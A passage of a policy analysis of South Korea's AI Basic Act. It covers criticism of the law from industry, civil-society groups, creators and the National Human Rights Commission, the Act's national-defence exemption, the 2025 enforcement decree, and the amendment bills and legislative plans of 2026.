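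ITIF's case against the computation threshold is stronger. The amount of computation used in training does not show how people will use a system or what harm it might cause, and developers can change a model's abilities considerably with little extra training. ITIF would drop the threshold and have the AI Safety Institute test systems already in use and publish the results. It would also replace compulsory labels, which are easy to remove, with voluntary standards for tracing the origin of content and with specific laws against harms such as deepfakes.

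For high-impact AI, ITIF wants ministries to set measurable results that systems must achieve, instead of requiring companies to write plans and reports. This would not necessarily be easier for companies, because proving that hiring software treats applicants fairly could be much harder than keeping a risk-management plan on file. ITIF objects partly to the kind of regulation in the Act, so its analysis does not fully support Yoo's wish for less regulation.

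The Korea Internet Corporations Association also found the Act too burdensome, while others, including Min, found it very light. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the Act's enforcement approach moderate compared with the EU's. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (Yang, 2025), a paper from a state research institute, places the Act between a European type of law that stresses basic rights and an American type that promotes industry, but closer to the American type. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2025) reports that when the ministry published the formal draft in November 2025, civil-society groups called the regulation virtually non-existent, while industry representatives said it would harm competitiveness.

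These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the critics compare the Act with different things. ITIF asks whether each duty does enough good to justify its burden, without comparing the Act with the EU's law. A duty can fail that test even if Europe's equivalent is heavier. A Korean start-up may likewise compare its position with having no AI law. The Korean law is plainly lighter than the European one on bans, the computation threshold and fines. That difference and the criticism from both sides do not settle whether the law is neither excessive nor insufficient.

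### Japan writes its own law

Japan, one of the two countries Yoo had named as having no AI law, passed one in 2025, before Korea's had taken effect and so before Korea had any experience of enforcement to offer. Japan could no longer serve as an example of an advanced country waiting for a model. The English title of Japan's law, as listed by Taiwan's intellectual property office (TIPO), refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology. The title of Korea's law also mentions establishing trust, though a title is weak evidence of what a law requires.

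## Protection of affected people and the military exemption

Companies complained that the AI Basic Act's requirements were too demanding, but other critics thought it didn't protect the public enough. In the judiciary committee on 17 December 2024, Yoo answered one of these critics, Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party, which was then in opposition. Kim objected to Article 4(2), which excludes AI for national defence or national security from the entire Act and lets a presidential decree define which systems qualify. According to Asia Economy, Kim said that this amounted to a blanket exclusion. He pointed to the tracking of lawmakers' locations during martial law two weeks earlier, and asked whether the authorities could use AI in the same way and whether the drafters had considered any other safeguard.

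Yoo replied that the Act should go ahead as a basic law and that parliament could pass new legislation on defence if necessary. Kim then proposed counting defence AI as high-impact, which would have brought it under the Act's duties on risk management and human oversight. Yoo gave the same answer and said the Act was meant to work this way.

### Why the basic law came first

Yoo could give the same reply to almost any call for a stronger rule, because he only had to say that another law could deal with the omission, without defending it. There are good reasons to divide the work this way. The science ministry has no special knowledge of weapons, and commanders would be reluctant to show civilian inspectors how a military system works. The EU AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Korea's exemption was not unusual in itself.

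But the reply assumes that parliament will return to the subject and that people can safely wait until it does. The later laws may restrain the same ministries that are best placed to draft them. Industry did not have to wait, because lawmakers put its support programmes in the basic law.

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, argue that the Act could have covered defence and security AI and still left room for special laws. Their report comes from two digital-rights organisations, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights. Kim Hyun, another Democratic Party lawmaker, noted in committee that the Act already gives way to other laws that contain special provisions. Kim was arguing against a copyright clause, but the same rule would have let a later military law override the Act even without a military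 exemption.

The choice about the exemption therefore mattered mainly for the period before a special law existed. Under the exemption, the Act places no duties on military systems until then. If lawmakers had dropped the exemption and accepted Kim Yong-min's proposal, the duties for high-impact AI would have applied until parliament passed a better law.

According to Chang and colleagues, lawmakers added the exemption at the request of the National Intelligence Service. Their report calls the provision "toxic", the word the press had used for the ministry's power to investigate companies. Chang and colleagues distrust the exemption because the intelligence service has a record of human-rights violations and political interference, and because the army had just taken part in martial law.

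### What the critics wanted

The Act defines an affected person as someone whose life, safety or rights are influenced by an AI product or service. This includes people who never chose to use it, such as job applicants screened by an employer's software. Civil-society groups had wanted the law to protect these people since the previous Assembly. During drafting, four organisations sent parliament a joint opinion asking for more safety and security measures, according to MLex's *South Korea civil society groups demand AI law contain more safety*. Groups also submitted detailed papers around the time of the science committee's hearing on 24 September 2024, but the committee approved the combined bill after only two meetings of its review subcommittee.

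The groups then wrote a complete bill of their own, which reached parliament only as a petition. Kim Nam-geun of the Democratic Party introduced it on 3 December 2024, the day President Yoon declared martial law. By then the science committee had approved the official text. The petition had little chance of changing the Act, but the groups hoped it would help with later amendments.

They wanted an AI law quickly because Korean institutions were already using AI without regulation, Jinbonet's president, Oh Byoung-il, wrote for APC, an international network of digital-rights groups. Oh rejected the view, held by government and industry, that Korea could promote AI first and add rules gradually. He cited recruitment software in public institutions and police cameras that can identify and track people.

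The groups' best-known demand was a list of banned uses. The government answered that only the European Union had such bans and that they could hold back industry. This answer did not settle whether employers, for example, should be free to use software to read their workers' emotions.

Chang and colleagues also found the high-impact category too narrow. They could not tell whether it covered emotion recognition, systems meant to influence elections, AI that helps courts reach judgments, or biometric analysis outside criminal investigations. They considered the penalties weak and doubted that requiring only an effort to assess effects on basic rights would achieve much. The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, had published a tool for these assessments in May 2024, but Chang and colleagues say the ministry ignored it.

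The same report acknowledges that the final Act improved on the government's earlier proposal by defining affected persons, strengthening the labelling rules and classing the assessment of school pupils as a high-impact use. It also welcomes the ministry's power to investigate companies and the right of affected people to file complaints. Yoo's later promise not to investigate every complaint reassured companies but weakened one of the few tools the Act gives to people harmed by AI.

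### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company's hiring software gives an applicant a low score, and the company turns the applicant down.

Under Article 3 of the Act, affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI decision, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Critics object that this is a general principle and that the Act does not set out remedies. An affected person can complain to the ministry, and if officials find a violation, they can order the AI system's provider to correct it. But the Act gives the affected person no right to a new decision or to compensation.

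The Personal Information Protection Act may also help. Chang and colleagues explain that it lets people refuse a decision, or demand an explanation of it, if the decision significantly affects their rights and was made by a fully automated system using their personal data. The applicant could use these rights if the software rejected candidates by itself.

The applicant would probably lose the right if a manager made the final choice, because the decision would no longer be fully automated. The manager's involvement could also take the software out of the AI Basic Act's high-impact category. The applicant could then lose protection under both laws, even if the manager followed the software's ranking every time. Chang and colleagues mention a similar problem with COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, where judges reviewed the results but could still end up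 relying on them.

### Creators and training data

Writers, musicians and film-makers had a different complaint. Companies can train AI on their work without telling them, and the Act does not require developers to disclose what they used. The culture ministry asked for a disclosure clause in December 2024, but Yoo dismissed the request as already settled. Kim Hyun, an opposition lawmaker, also opposed the clause and made much the same argument as Yoo, saying that copyright rules could go into another law.

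On 14 May 2025, while Yoo was still in office, fifteen creators' organisations asked the government and parliament to strengthen the Act. Asia Business Daily's *Mandate Disclosure of Training Works and Compliance with Copyright Law* reports that the organisations accepted that the AI industry was important for national competitiveness but warned that a policy of promotion alone could destroy the creative ecosystem. They wanted the Act to require disclosure of the works used in training, compliance with copyright law and fair compensation.

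They argued for disclosure because Korean AI companies were refusing to reveal their training data, calling it a trade secret, while creators who sued had to prove their case. A songwriter who suspects that a company trained a music generator on her songs may be unable to prove it without a list of the training data. Telling creators to rely on existing copyright law does not solve this problem, because they need that information to use the law.

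### The dispute after Yoo

President Lee Jae Myung took office in June 2025 promising full support for AI. On 27 June, MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025) reported a joint statement in which Jinbonet and four other organisations asked for compensation procedures for harm caused by AI, limits on its use by public authorities and control of military AI. Yoo remained minister for another three weeks, but the groups were addressing the new president's priorities.

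By September, critics of the Act were defending it against a proposal, made by a group of lawmakers in April, to suspend its regulatory provisions for three years from January 2026. The National Human Rights Commission asked the Speaker of the Assembly to treat the proposal with caution, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). It considered the Act's duties necessary for transparency, safety and reliability from a system's planning through its operation. The duties took effect in January 2026, with a grace period for enforcement.

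The draft enforcement decree of November 2025, published under Yoo's successor Bae Kyung-hoon, disappointed the groups again. Lee reports that hospitals using AI for diagnosis, employers using it for hiring and banks using it for loans would count only as users, and so would have no duty to explain how they used it. Affected people deal directly with these organisations, but the draft would have left many to seek an explanation from a software company they had never heard of.

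Workplace surveillance also remained largely outside the high-impact category. In August 2025, Hyundai Steel deployed robot patrol dogs at its plant in Dangjin, and critics called them a way to monitor workers. Lee thinks the robots are unlikely to count as high-impact, because the draft rules generally left out surveillance that posed no direct danger to life or physical safety.

The Commission sent the ministry its own criticisms on 21 December. Eight days later, a coalition of unions, lawyers, consumer groups and digital-rights organisations urged the government to accept them in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, which lists eight proposals. The Commission wanted the decree to explicitly protect job applicants, patients and borrowers, and to treat emotion recognition in workplaces and schools as high-impact AI at a minimum. It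 also wanted the ministry to delete the exceptions that let officials decline to investigate a complaint, because the Act did not authorise the government to create exceptions by decree.

The Commission also recommended lowering the computation threshold for the safety duties from 10^26 operations, which no Korean system had reached, to 10^25. The lower threshold would not have covered a dangerous model trained with less computation, but it would have made the duties more likely to apply to someone in Korea. The government kept 10^26 in the final decree.

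The Commission objected that the draft's defence exemption let the defence minister, the intelligence chief and the national police chief designate exempt systems too broadly and arbitrarily. It wanted the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body, to review these designations. The objection bears out Kim Yong-min's warning a year earlier about leaving the definition to a decree. Including the police chief made the exemption especially wide, since police systems are more likely than weapons to affect people inside Korea.

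The ministry held an explanatory session on 24 December, two days after the public comment period ended. The coalition suspected that officials mainly wanted to hear from industry, but it based this suspicion on the ministry's earlier conduct and did not know what was discussed at the session.

Chang Yeo-kyung, director of the Institute for Digital Rights, who co-wrote the 2025 report, made a broader complaint in *AI Governance and Information Rights*, an interview published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation in June 2026. Chang said the ministry had excluded civil society from the making of the Act and had not consulted the Human Rights Commission. Chang also objected that the ministry and its own agencies privately review assessments of AI's effects on basic rights.

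The charge of exclusion covers more than one minister's term, and it is too strong as a description of the Act's whole history. In April 2023, before Yoo took office, the ministry replied in writing to the groups' criticisms. It later said that it had changed the bill to reflect their views, and it did remove the "allow first" clause that they and the Commission opposed. But Chang and colleagues write that officials told companies in private meetings that they had incorporated the opposing views only minimally. Although the critics had a chance to comment, they had little influence on the duties in the Act.

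### Which later laws arrived

Yoo's reply to Kim Yong-min depended on later legislation. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports that lawmakers introduced 477 bills mentioning AI between the start of the current Assembly in May 2024 and 19 October 2026. They introduced 170 during the four years of the previous Assembly.

The measures that passed mostly served the industry. The Assembly approved a special law on data centres in the first half of 2026. Chang complained in the Heinrich Böll Foundation interview that the committees responsible for the environment were not consulted, and that civil-society groups learned of the bill only after the science committee had approved it. In October Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported that an amendment to the AI Basic Act on training data had passed. Organisations that build training data in government projects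 will have to share it through the public platform AI Hub. This helps developers find data, but it does not show creators whether a company has used their work.

Lawmakers also proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. All nine were still before parliament on 7 August, when Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, described most of them:

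| Lead sponsor | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Companies would set limits in advance on what AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, may do |
| Lee Hun-gi, Democratic Party | The Act would state that developers may train AI on data that is not personal information |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | Simple editing with AI, such as colour correction, would need no label |
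| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Public bodies would have to check security before using AI and control its access to their systems |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Developers would add machine-readable marks to AI output, and service providers would add marks that users can recognise |
| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | The government could designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety |
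| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | AI that strongly influences decisions about workers' positions, tasks and management would count as high-impact |

Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups whom the government must protect as vulnerable to AI. This bill and Jeon's come closest to what the civil-society groups wanted. The Act already covers hiring, and Jeon's bill would extend protection to what happens to people after they are hired. Jeon's bill might not cover Hyundai Steel's robot dogs, unless the company used their recordings to make decisions about workers. As Ahn describes them, none of the bills would ban any use of AI or give affected people a right to compensation. Lee Hun-gi's bill could worsen the creators' position, depending on how it treats copyrighted work.

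On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a plan for AI legislation under which ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, wanted ministries to base their rules on the Act so that companies could predict them and citizens could feel secure, according to Electronic Times' *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (2026). Yoo had also treated the basic law as central, but he had referred his critics to separate laws. Under Ha's plan, most of those critics will have to seek changes to the Act or other existing laws.

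Under the plan, ministries are also to clarify companies' current duties instead of adding new ones. Kim Dong-won reports that the government will make an exception for misuse of AI, seeking quick legislation if a danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights becomes real and existing laws cannot deal with it. Oh had argued in 2025 that such harm was already happening, so the critics and the government may disagree about whether the condition for new protections has been met.

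The committee wants to consider a separate law first mainly for defence and national security, because the AI Basic Act does not apply to them. Lawmakers received a bill for defence in January 2026, the month the Act took effect, and in October the defence ministry told parliament that it wanted the bill enacted by the end of the year. According to Financial News, the ministry expects the bill to support the systematic development of military AI and make it safe and reliable. *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다* (Park Jong-jin, 2026) reported in September that the National AI Strategy Committee had also promised to support the bill's quick passage.

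Yoo was thus right that a defence law could follow, but almost two years after he said so, the committee was still planning how to fill the gap. A law on military AI may not fill all of it. Kim Yong-min had asked about the tracking of lawmakers, which the police or the intelligence service could also do, and a law written for the armed forces would not necessarily bind them.
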